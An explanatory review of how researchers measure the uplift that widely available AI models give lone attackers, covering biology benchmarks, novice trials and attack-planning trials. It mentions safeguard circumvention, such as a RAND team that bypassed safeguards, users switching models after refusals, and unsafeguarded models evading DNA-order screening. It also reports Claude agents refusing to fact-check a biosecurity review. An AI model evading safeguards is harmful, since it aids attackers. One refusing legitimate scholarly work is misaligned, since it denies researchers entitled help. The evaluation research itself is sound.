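# How much widely available AI models help unvetted individuals do serious harm

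## What uplift means and how it is measured

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than without it. Researchers, AI developers and governments use the word mainly about dangerous tasks, such as planning a biological attack, breaking into a computer network or defrauding strangers. Nearly all the AI models they study are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can answer questions and carry out instructions. The most capable general-purpose models of their time are called frontier models, and the public can use models at or close to that level for little money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 for each million tokens (fragments of words) that a user sends to Fable 5.2 and $40 for each million that the model writes back, and a million tokens would fill several novels.

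The size of the uplift depends on how much harm a would-be attacker could have done without an LLM, using the search engines, instructional videos, textbooks and free hacking software that already existed. Cheap access to a model is therefore not enough to establish how much more harm that person can do with it.

### The person and the account

An unvetted individual here means someone who acts alone, without an institution's support, using an ordinary account and a private individual's money. Nobody has checked who they are or what they want the model for. This definition excludes states, organised groups that can divide the work among specialists, and people whose jobs give them access to dangerous materials. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale of attackers that runs from OC1, amateur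 attempts, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. A lone individual usually belongs near the bottom of this scale.

Unvetted users can still be skilled, since a biology graduate with a grudge can open the same account as anyone else. Most experiments nonetheless study novices, people with little or no training in the field being tested, and they define novices differently. For biology, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) required at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone with a degree in one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) recruited people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, some of them from fields such as English and philosophy.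 A result for one group may not hold for the other.

Researchers also cannot recruit real attackers. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies or were running them. The experts described using students and professionals as stand-ins, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. A paid student may give up sooner than a fanatic, but may also be more patient and better organised than most people who fantasise about violence.

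How much a model helps someone do harm depends as much on the account they use as on who they are. Ordinary access means using a model through a public account, with no check of identity or purpose. Developers put safeguards on these accounts to stop the model from helping with harm. These safeguards are trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and account bans. Vetted access means using a stronger or less restricted model after the developer has checked the user's identity, employer or purpose. Anthropic offers the same underlying model both ways, as Fable to everyone and as Mythos to organisations that apply and qualify. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative enough to block most cybersecurity work, including harmless work. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models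 for vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Open-weight models fall outside this arrangement. Anyone can download, run and alter them, so the maker cannot enforce safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that copies can run on private systems where nobody monitors them, and that the maker cannot take the release back.

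The model's capabilities and its safeguards both limit the uplift someone can get from an ordinary account. Some experimenters deliberately remove the safeguards. In the laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave participants models with the safety filters off. Such a trial measures how much the model could help a novice, which may be more than the public product would.

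### Compared with what?

The counterfactual is what the person would have achieved without the AI model, using the tools already available. Every uplift figure depends on a counterfactual, even if it is unstated. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains over openly available documents, search engines and common software. This is a demanding standard, and the right one for asking what LLMs have added to the world, because a model adds nothing by repeating what is already on the first page of search results.

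Measured uplift depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 in 100 people can complete a task with a new frontier model, while 2 can with no help, 8 with a search engine, 10 with a search engine and the usual software tools, 12 or 13 with a free open-weight model, and 16 with last year's frontier model. Someone could then truthfully report that the new model makes people 10 times, twice or 1.25 times as likely to succeed, depending on whether the baseline is no help, a search engine with the usual tools, or last year's model. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said of the comparison that "it's always relative to something", and gave the example of programmers, who had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants.

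Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to their models' risk relative to competitors' models. This comparison is reasonable up to a point, since a new model adds little risk if an equally capable one with weaker safeguards is already available. But small increases compound. If five releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by a quarter over the previous release, the chance roughly triples, though no single release looks alarming. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes this objection in general form and recommends that developers declare whether they measure against a world without modern AI or against the riskiest models already available. Both comparisons are legitimate.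 The first measures how much LLMs have changed what an individual can do, and the second measures how much one more release changes it.

Experiments estimate the counterfactual with a control group of participants who work without the AI model but usually have ordinary internet access. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers decide at random who gets the model, so they can attribute a difference in results to the model and not to the kind of person who likes using it. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition in which the model does the task alone, since participants who have the model may simply be passing along its answers.

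Keeping AI out of the control group has become difficult. Search engines now display AI-written answers, as the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns, and participants can use chatbots at home. Zhang and colleagues had their control group use a search tab without AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked LLMs on the study's laptops and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasionally using AI tools. If the tools help, such use makes the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift. Strict blocking also makes the comparison less realistic, because fewer and fewer people have an internet without AI.

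"Uplift" implies improvement, although a model can also mislead its user and leave them worse off. Organisations also use the word to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND, a research institute, has applied it to any gain in human performance from AI, while OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next.

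### What can improve

A model can help someone answer more questions correctly or write a better plan without making them more successful at the lab or computer work itself. For planning, Gupta and colleagues separately measure how much a model helps a person make a plan from scratch and how much it improves a plan the person already has.

Speed is a separate measure from success rate. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with LLMs succeeded at one task, growing cells, about six days sooner than the control group, but no larger share of them completed the core sequence of tasks. Saving six days matters to an attacker who would otherwise have lost patience, but hardly at all to one with a year to spare.

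Uplift can also come from greater reach. Murray and colleagues distinguish between the chance that an attack succeeds, the number of attacks a person can launch, and the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims. Suppose a fraudster writes 20 personal messages a day and fools 5% of the recipients, which makes one victim. With a model, the fraudster sends 400 slightly worse messages a day and fools 4%. A test that scored single messages would show that the model made the fraudster less effective, even though the number of victims rose from 1 to 16 a day.

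### Ratios and percentage points

Two measures express the size of an uplift. The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it; a ratio of 1 means no difference. The percentage-point difference is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it.

A risk ratio reported without its starting rate does not show how many more people succeed with the model's help. If a model raises the success rate from 1% to 4% on one hypothetical task and from 20% to 80% on another, the risk ratio is 4 for both. The differences are 3 and 60 percentage points, so if 1,000 people tried each task, the model would produce 30 additional successes on the first and 600 on the second. The difference is also incomplete without the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 50% to 53% are both 3 points, but the first makes success at a nearly impossible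 task four times as likely.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because researchers can compare it across tasks with different scoring. They suggest 5 as an example of the smallest ratio worth designing a safety study around. That figure would not suit every task, because the ratio cannot exceed 5 if 20% of people succeed unaided, or 2 if half do. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they did not have. That sign deserves some caution in small trials, because a control group of 20 with no successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

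The size of an uplift figure also depends on which outcome is measured. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group on sets of biology questions and problems. This result doesn't show a fourfold rise in the chance of an attack.

A ratio of success rates is imprecise when successes are rare. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 participants with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 and the difference is about −1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with a model that cuts the success rate to about a quarter or one that more than doubles it. Samples of this size are typical of the field. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their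 experts had a median of 110 participants. If 110 people were split evenly between two groups, and the true success rates were 4% with the model and 1% without it, about two people would succeed with the model and one or none without it.

Methodologists disagree about how strict the threshold for claiming an effect should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold for new effects that allows a 0.5% chance of a false alarm when the model has no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the customary 5% and want trials large enough to detect 95% of the effects that matter, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. Their argument seems stronger for decisions about precautions. With a fixed number of participants, a stricter threshold means more missed effects, and "no significant difference" in a small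 trial is weak evidence of safety.

### Chains of steps, and how many people try

Most serious attacks require several steps to succeed in sequence. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, have experts grade each stage of a plan, from acquiring resources to delivery. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is the product of their individual chances of success. The table shows this calculation for an invented five-step task.

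| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 50% at every step | about 3% |
| 60% at every step | about 8% |
| One step certain, the other four at 50% | about 6% |
| One step at 5%, the other four at 50% | about 0.3% |
| One step at 5%, the other four certain | 5% |

Modest help on every step of a task can raise the overall chance of success more than perfect help on one step. If a task has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, adding ten percentage points to every step multiplies the overall chance by about two and a half, while making one step certain only doubles it. If a model made four of the steps trivial but a person had only a 5% chance of completing the fifth, that person would still fail 19 times in 20. So a large uplift on one part of a task, however well measured, is weak evidence of uplift on the whole until one knows which step is hardest.

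Multiplying the average success rates for each step probably underestimates the overall chance of success, because a person who is good at one step is probably good at the next. People can also try again after a failure. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of success per try, allowing three independent tries at each step raises the chance of passing a step to 87.5% and the chance of passing all five from 3% to about 51%. A model that only saves time can therefore raise the chance of success by allowing more attempts, provided that a failure does not injure the attacker, use up scarce material or alert the police.

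Murray and colleagues estimate the expected harm in a year by multiplying four quantities: the number of people who attempt an attack, the number of attempts each person makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage done by each success. This calculation can reverse the lesson of the earlier example. If 10,000 people a year try something once each and the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 4%, it causes 300 additional successes. If five people try something else once each and the model raises their chance from 20% to 80%, it causes three. The three additional successes can still do more harm than the 300 if each does much more damage, for example if the three are mass poisonings and the 300 are emptied bank accounts.

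A model can also change how many people try. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) accounts for this by starting from how long a harmful project would take a novice and how many novices would be willing to spend that long, first without the AI assistant and then with it. Safeguards count as extra hours spent looking for a way around them. Uplift is the difference in risk between the two cases. The weak point is the estimate of how many novices would be willing, because trials assign the task to their participants and so measure only what happens when people try, not how many would choose to.

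### Kinds of evidence

Knowledge tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, to score a model alone or a novice working with one. They can show whether correct information is within reach, but they don't test manual skill. In planning trials, people write out an attack on paper and experts grade it, which can show whether the graders think the plans improve. Laboratory trials put people in a wet lab, where they handle physical materials such as cells and liquids. These trials can test tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to explain, but only on harmless substitutes for the real task. Forecasts collect expert estimates of events too rare to count, so they measure informed belief. Hacking tests often run the model as an agent, which carries out the task itself using software tools. They can show how little skill the human needs, though usually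 against targets that the testers chose or built. Crime reports document real offenders and victims, but they have no control group and cover only the cases that somebody noticed. In audits of public products, auditors send harmful requests to models with their safeguards in place and record the answers. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* presents one such audit, for terrorism. An audit can show what the safeguards let through, but not whether the answers would have helped someone who already had a search engine.

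All these methods depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected AI tools to give a complete beginner little uplift, but possibly a good deal to the same person six months later. Another stressed that a trial covers only one route to a harmful result, so finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Results also become outdated, because a large human trial takes months and new models are released in the meantime. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using the relation between scores and uplift in earlier trials. These predictions would be only as good as the trials, and the researchers' own review found that existing trials suffer from small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare.

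## Biology knowledge tests, with and without a novice using the model

A biology benchmark needs no volunteers or laboratory, so AI developers can run one on every new model. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was substantially more informative about real risk than the other two widely used benchmarks. Its questions are meant to test practical know-how, while the others draw heavily on published research and textbook facts.

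### Models on their own

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built VCT from 322 questions about practical virology, with an emphasis on diagnosing failed laboratory procedures. Many questions require interpreting an image. The test covers methods that could be used in medicine or weapons, but SecureBio left out openly hazardous material. Another AI developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

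Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. For comparison, SecureBio gave the test to virologists, who averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except an LLM or a colleague.

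In 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of these experts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later became the first model to beat all of them, and in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second, scoring 52.0%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that model, and OpenAI's system card (the safety document released with a new model) for GPT-6 Astra gives 57.8%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) has the most recent result, which is about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 close to it at the top of the chart.

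GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a revised version of VCT that is harder to answer by shortcuts, so guessing from the wording of the options probably doesn't explain much of its score. Progress on SecureBio's other knowledge tests has been less steady. Scores on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work on the pathogens that experts consider most open to misuse, stayed between 64% and 67% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra improved slightly on that test but scored lower on two others.

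All these scores depend on how the tester treats refusals. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its headline scores, which would give this model 60%. Counting refusals as wrong would give 36%, which is nearer to what someone with an ordinary account would get. OpenAI counts refusals as correct on its own biology tests to set an upper limit on what the model might know, which would give 76%. OpenAI attributed several large jumps in GPT-6 Astra's scores mostly to safety training, in a passage quoted in *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. SecureBio also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, and warns that its scores do not describe the help available to users when the safeguards are on.

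The experts' low average also shows that a VCT score cannot be a direct measure of the ability to do virology, since people who handle viruses for a living got fewer than one question in four completely right. A model that scores 61% knows a great deal that is useful in a virology laboratory, but it would not necessarily be nearly three times as good as a virologist at getting an experiment to work.

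AI developers nonetheless use tests of models to judge how much the models could help people. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A benchmark of the model alone can't establish this, because a novice has to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and decide when to stop checking. The model might help a novice a good deal less, or more, than its benchmark results suggest.

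### Novices with and without models

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the AI data company Scale AI, gave novices the same kinds of questions. Ten participants with no science background answered questions from six benchmarks over two months, alternating between working with LLMs and working with the internet only. Another 47 participants had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. Each of them typically did one long coding task and was randomly assigned to do it with or without LLMs.

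The six question benchmarks were VCT, three other SecureBio tests, a test of practical research skills called LAB-Bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. The coding work came from two further sets, one with three computational biology tasks and the other a six-part virology design exercise called Long-Form Virology. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most of the questions. The 13 hours mentioned in the study's abstract applied only to Long-Form Virology.

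People in the LLM condition could use several models side by side, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every half hour, all participants recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

Overall, LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one, so it is larger than the ratio of the two percentages, which is about 3.4. If the control group's true accuracy was 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 12% to 27% with LLMs. Results differed greatly between tasks.

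| Task | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task: designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Coding task: evading the screening of DNA orders | 0% | 0% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post written with AI assistance, objects that a fourfold gain is unimpressive when both scores are so low. This is partly right, because the control group on VCT did about as well as someone ticking boxes at random on the shorter questions, and almost any real help looks large as a multiple of that. But the LLM group's 17% is not low by the standard of these tests, since virologists average 22% on VCT. The strict marking also hides partial knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues counted how many boxes separated each answer from the correct one, the participants with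 LLMs were closer at every checkpoint on all three tests with this format.

Novices with LLMs outscored the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. They scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on VCT and 41.3% to 31.0% on the human-pathogen test, but did worse on a test of molecular biology methods, with 25.3% to the experts' 32.5%. The novices had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions and the experts had at most 30, so the scores don't show that novices with LLMs are better than experts under equal conditions. The experts might well have done better still with LLMs of their own. The result is still relevant to misuse, because an attacker has no such time limit.

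LLMs helped least on the tasks closest to misuse. Everyone in both groups scored zero on the task about evading DNA suppliers' order checks. On Long-Form Virology, a design exercise for a novel biological agent, the control group scored slightly higher than the group with LLMs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Scale AI's summary of the study suggests that the Long-Form Virology result arose because the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. If so, much of the LLMs' help on other tasks was in finding and sorting the right sources, and anyone who already has those sources would get less uplift. An attacker using an ordinary search engine would usually not know which paper was the key one, so an LLM would still help. But this explanation is a guess made after the fact, about one exercise that about 15 people attempted. The researchers also left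 a required instruction out of the participants' version of the last part, and scored people on seven criteria there but models on ten.

The score of zero on the DNA-screening task may already be out of date. On a harder successor to that task, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%, while every version with OpenAI's production safeguards refused every request. SecureBio tested the model alone, so the tests don't show whether a novice could use the results.

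### Better alone than with a novice

On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone scored higher than novices who could choose among several models, so the novices would have done better by copying its answers. On the test of molecular biology methods, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with LLMs scored 25.3%; on LAB-Bench, they scored 60.5% and 42.2%.

In 83.1% of cases, the participants' notes showed signs that they had checked the models' output, and in 51.9% the notes showed doubt about which of several conflicting models to believe. One participant described looking up a point of laboratory technique elsewhere after Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on it. Checking is normally good practice, but a novice who cannot judge an answer may replace a right one with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

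Humanity's Last Exam seems to be an exception, since novices with LLMs scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended questions, but the evidence is thin. The study used only 18 questions from this benchmark, with one participant on each, so the lead amounts to about one question. Some participants had also found the benchmark's questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

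The gap between models and their users has two opposing implications for risk. First, the study may understate what a novice could get from an LLM. People are still learning to use these tools, and a more trusting or more practised user of the same models would have scored higher. Models have also improved since the study. Its participants used models from 2025, the best of which still trailed some of the human experts on VCT, and nobody has repeated the study with a model that scores 61% on that test.

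Benchmark scores also understate the risk of trusting a model without checking its answers. A wrong answer on a test loses one mark, but in a laboratory it can waste weeks of work and scarce material, and a model that gets 61% of VCT questions completely right makes at least one mistake on each of the other 39%. Novices are poorly equipped to notice these mistakes. When participants with LLMs said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. So LLMs made participants more accurate and somewhat better at judging their own answers, but participants who felt certain were still wrong more often than not. An attacker would sometimes discover such mistakes when an experiment failed and could then take the result back to the model, which no participant in this study could do.

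### What the 89.6% figure counts

The study's abstract states that 89.6% of participants with LLMs "reported little difficulty" in obtaining information relevant to misuse. The researchers did not ask participants about safeguards, though that wording suggests they did. After each task, participants wrote a paragraph or more about how it had gone, with prompts about where the LLM had been unhelpful or frustrating. An LLM then checked the notes for complaints about refusals or safety filters, and found none from 89.6% of these participants.

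Not mentioning trouble is weaker evidence than reporting easy access. A participant who got past a single refusal by rephrasing the question might not have written it down. The percentages for this group also all fit a total of 77, although only 57 people took part in the whole study, so the figure probably counts some people more than once. If so, 8 of 77 sets of notes mentioned trouble. The coding also looks noisy, because it flagged an "LLM refusal" for 24.7% of the group with LLMs and 22.1% of the control group, which had no LLM.

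*Novice Uplift?* makes the more basic objection that most of the tasks were too harmless to set off safeguards, with Long-Form Virology the only real exception. A lack of refusals on harmless tasks is weak evidence of how the models handle dangerous requests. This objection applies well to VCT, from which SecureBio deliberately excluded openly hazardous material, but it goes too far for the human-pathogen test. Claude Opus 4, one of the models available to participants in the second half of the study, refused more than 90% of the questions when SecureBio ran that test on it.

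Yet novices with LLMs scored 41.3% on that test. The most likely reason is that they could use other models. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, and a third of all messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is realistic, since anyone can open accounts with several companies, and it suggests that one developer's refusals achieve little while comparable models answer the same question. The blog post points out that Zhang and colleagues did not report whether people switched models after a refusal. The researchers' software logged almost every message, so the data to settle this should exist.

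The figure is harder to apply to someone with an ordinary account for two reasons. Participants used the models through the researchers' own tool rather than the public apps, whose filters may differ. Some participants, though new to biology, also had experience testing LLMs or writing prompts for them, which most people lack.

Safeguards have also changed since 2025. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reports that he tried to have Claude agents check the facts in a review of the biosecurity literature. Nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject matter, so he went back to checking by hand. This is one scholar's anecdote, and a paper about biological weapons probably triggers more filters than a question about a failed experiment. But it suggests that the 89.6% figure describes the models of 2025 better than those of late 2026.

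Zhang and colleagues conclude that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. They did not test this. Such answers would also deceive the honest researchers who ask the same questions.

### How far to trust the uplift

The estimate of uplift on the question benchmarks comes from only ten people. Together they answered many questions, including 60 from VCT and 40 from the human-pathogen test, so luck with individual questions is a smaller concern than the choice of participants. They were paid staff with their own habits and abilities, and another ten people might have used the models much better or worse. It helps that each person alternated between conditions and so served as their own comparison.

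More people took part in the coding tasks, but only about 15 attempted each one, so one participant's result could move a group's average by more than ten percentage points. That could explain the five-point difference on Long-Form Virology, but the 61-point difference on the DNA-fragment task is too large.

The researchers classed all participants as biology novices based on self-reported backgrounds, but one control participant mentioned drawing on past laboratory work. If some people in the control condition knew more biology than a novice, the true uplift for complete beginners could be larger than the measured uplift.

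Participants knew whether they had an LLM, which may have affected how hard they tried. They earned $28 or $50 an hour whatever their score, and could stop once they felt they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. Someone with only a search engine and a virology paper they couldn't understand might have given up early. If so, the study exaggerates the uplift for a determined attacker, who would have more reason to continue. Cheating by the control group would have made the uplift look smaller. The study could not rule this out, but most of the people answering written questions worked in person and gained nothing from a higher score.

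The changing set of models matters less, because few people used Claude Opus 4, which arrived halfway through, and Zhang and colleagues found that it made no significant difference. These flaws leave the exact multiple in doubt, but not whether LLMs helped. Novices with LLMs did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks, often by margins too large for a few careless participants to produce. The study establishes that people with little biology training could answer hard biology questions much better with the LLMs of 2025 than with a search engine.

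### From right answers to real risk

Ho and Berg point to two obstacles that such questions leave out. The first is tacit manual skill. VCT tests know-how that rarely appears in print, but only what a written question can cover. The second is infrastructure. Virologists say that making a synthetic virus takes a well-equipped laboratory that is expensive to set up and run, and hard to acquire unnoticed. An LLM can at best advise on getting one, whereas in hacking it can carry out much of the attack itself.

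Ho and Berg note that expert virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other bottlenecks, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. A trained laboratory worker with harmful intentions might lack only the specialist troubleshooting knowledge that VCT measures, while someone with no biology training and no laboratory would lack nearly everything else as well. The same increase in knowledge could therefore matter much more for the trained worker, though Zhang and colleagues measured it mainly in people without that training.

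Ho and Berg also observe that a model that fails a test of virology knowledge probably adds little risk, while a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. In June 2025 they concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that LLMs could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out, and that Anthropic had been largely justified in tightening its safeguards as a precaution. Models have scored higher since then, which removes most of the reassurance that low scores could give. The higher scores do much less to show that the danger is real, especially as Hong and colleagues found no higher completion rate in the laboratory.

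Turner's review is mainly about the gap between scores and risk. It draws on benchmarks, trials with human participants, studies of DNA screening and developers' safety policies. Murray and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying four factors. A VCT score is relevant to only one of them, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and to only some of the steps in that attempt.

Developers have begun to build tests that resemble laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, on the grounds that benchmarks built from the polished figures in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday lab work. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one test in which the model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis,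 and another in which it completes as much as it can of a simulated laboratory workflow.

Models have so far been worse at prediction than at recall. GPT-6 Astra, which beats the average virologist on VCT by more than 35 percentage points, scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how proteins function, below OpenAI's provisional warning level of 0.60. That level concerns help for experts who want to design something new, and a novice copying a known method would need less of this ability. But a novice whose experiment fails in an undocumented way would need some of it, and would also have to do the physical lab work.

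## Trials in which people write plans for a biological attack

In planning trials, people write a plan for a biological attack, or for one part of it, but don't build anything. Usually some people use an LLM and others use only the internet. Participants have to work out what to ask and how the answers fit together, as an attacker would, whereas a benchmark supplies the questions. Specialists grade each plan against a rubric that lists what a workable plan would have to contain. Some rubrics also list critical failures, mistakes that would each make the plan fail.

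### The first trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, tested two LLMs from 2023. Teams had up to seven weeks to plan a large-scale attack, with at most 80 hours of work per member. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of the LLMs.

According to AI CERTs, a certification company, experts scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale. Teams with LLMs averaged 0.22 points lower than internet-only teams. If the LLMs made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large almost two times in three (p = 0.64). Teams with one of the two LLMs scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. RAND concluded that the LLMs of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

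The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The main comparison involved 36 people, but they worked in teams and so produced far fewer than 36 plans. If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the true effect of using an LLM could be anywhere from about a point worse to almost a point better. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a forum post, quotes a passage in which RAND conceded that its method was sensitive to who was on each team.

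The models had their usual safeguards, which may have blocked some of the information they could have provided. A separate team that focused on bypassing those safeguards got the highest score in the study, though one team's score could be luck.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger, much shorter trial. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. They had five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Each task involved a different agent, so that nobody would learn how to make a weapon from start to finish. A specialist graded the answers without knowing who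 had used GPT-4, and a second specialist checked the grades.

With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although the gain in total accuracy would have been if OpenAI had tested only that. GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks feel easier. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift".

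The gain in completeness is less convincing than the gain in accuracy. LLMs write at length, while people using a search engine don't always write down every detail they find, so OpenAI could not tell whether participants with GPT-4 knew more or just recorded more. Extra detail would have raised accuracy scores less, because participants who missed an early step got no points for the later steps that depended on it.

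OpenAI was also surprised by how much dangerous information its participants could find with an ordinary search, which left GPT-4 less to add. It suspected that a lack of laboratory access and training hinders attackers more than a lack of information. OpenAI later tested whether GPT-4o helped experts and novices answer similar questions, and rated that model's biological risk as low.

### How a planning trial led to stricter safeguards

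Few companies have published trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers in July and credited only Anthropic with publishing one. It did not count OpenAI's trial, presumably because the model tested was out of date by then. Much of the evidence on newer models therefore comes from one developer.

The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave contractors up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

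| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

These are ratios of average scores, not of success rates. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so strictly speaking the success rate was zero in all three groups. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. The company presents this as an update to RAND's null result, since models had improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025. The lack of safeguards may also explain part of the difference between the two results.

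Anthropic uses tests like this one to help decide which safeguards a model needs. Under its policy at the time, a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make such weapons needed stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic considered a ratio of 2.8 or less in the planning trial acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a sign of significant additional risk.

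Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That judgment was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists had also questioned Opus 4 at length and reported that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, though they thought its mistakes would still have stopped many attackers.

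The upper line, a ratio of 5, was badly chosen because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with Claude would have produced a ratio of 4. Any decision therefore had to rest on the lower line and on Anthropic's judgement.

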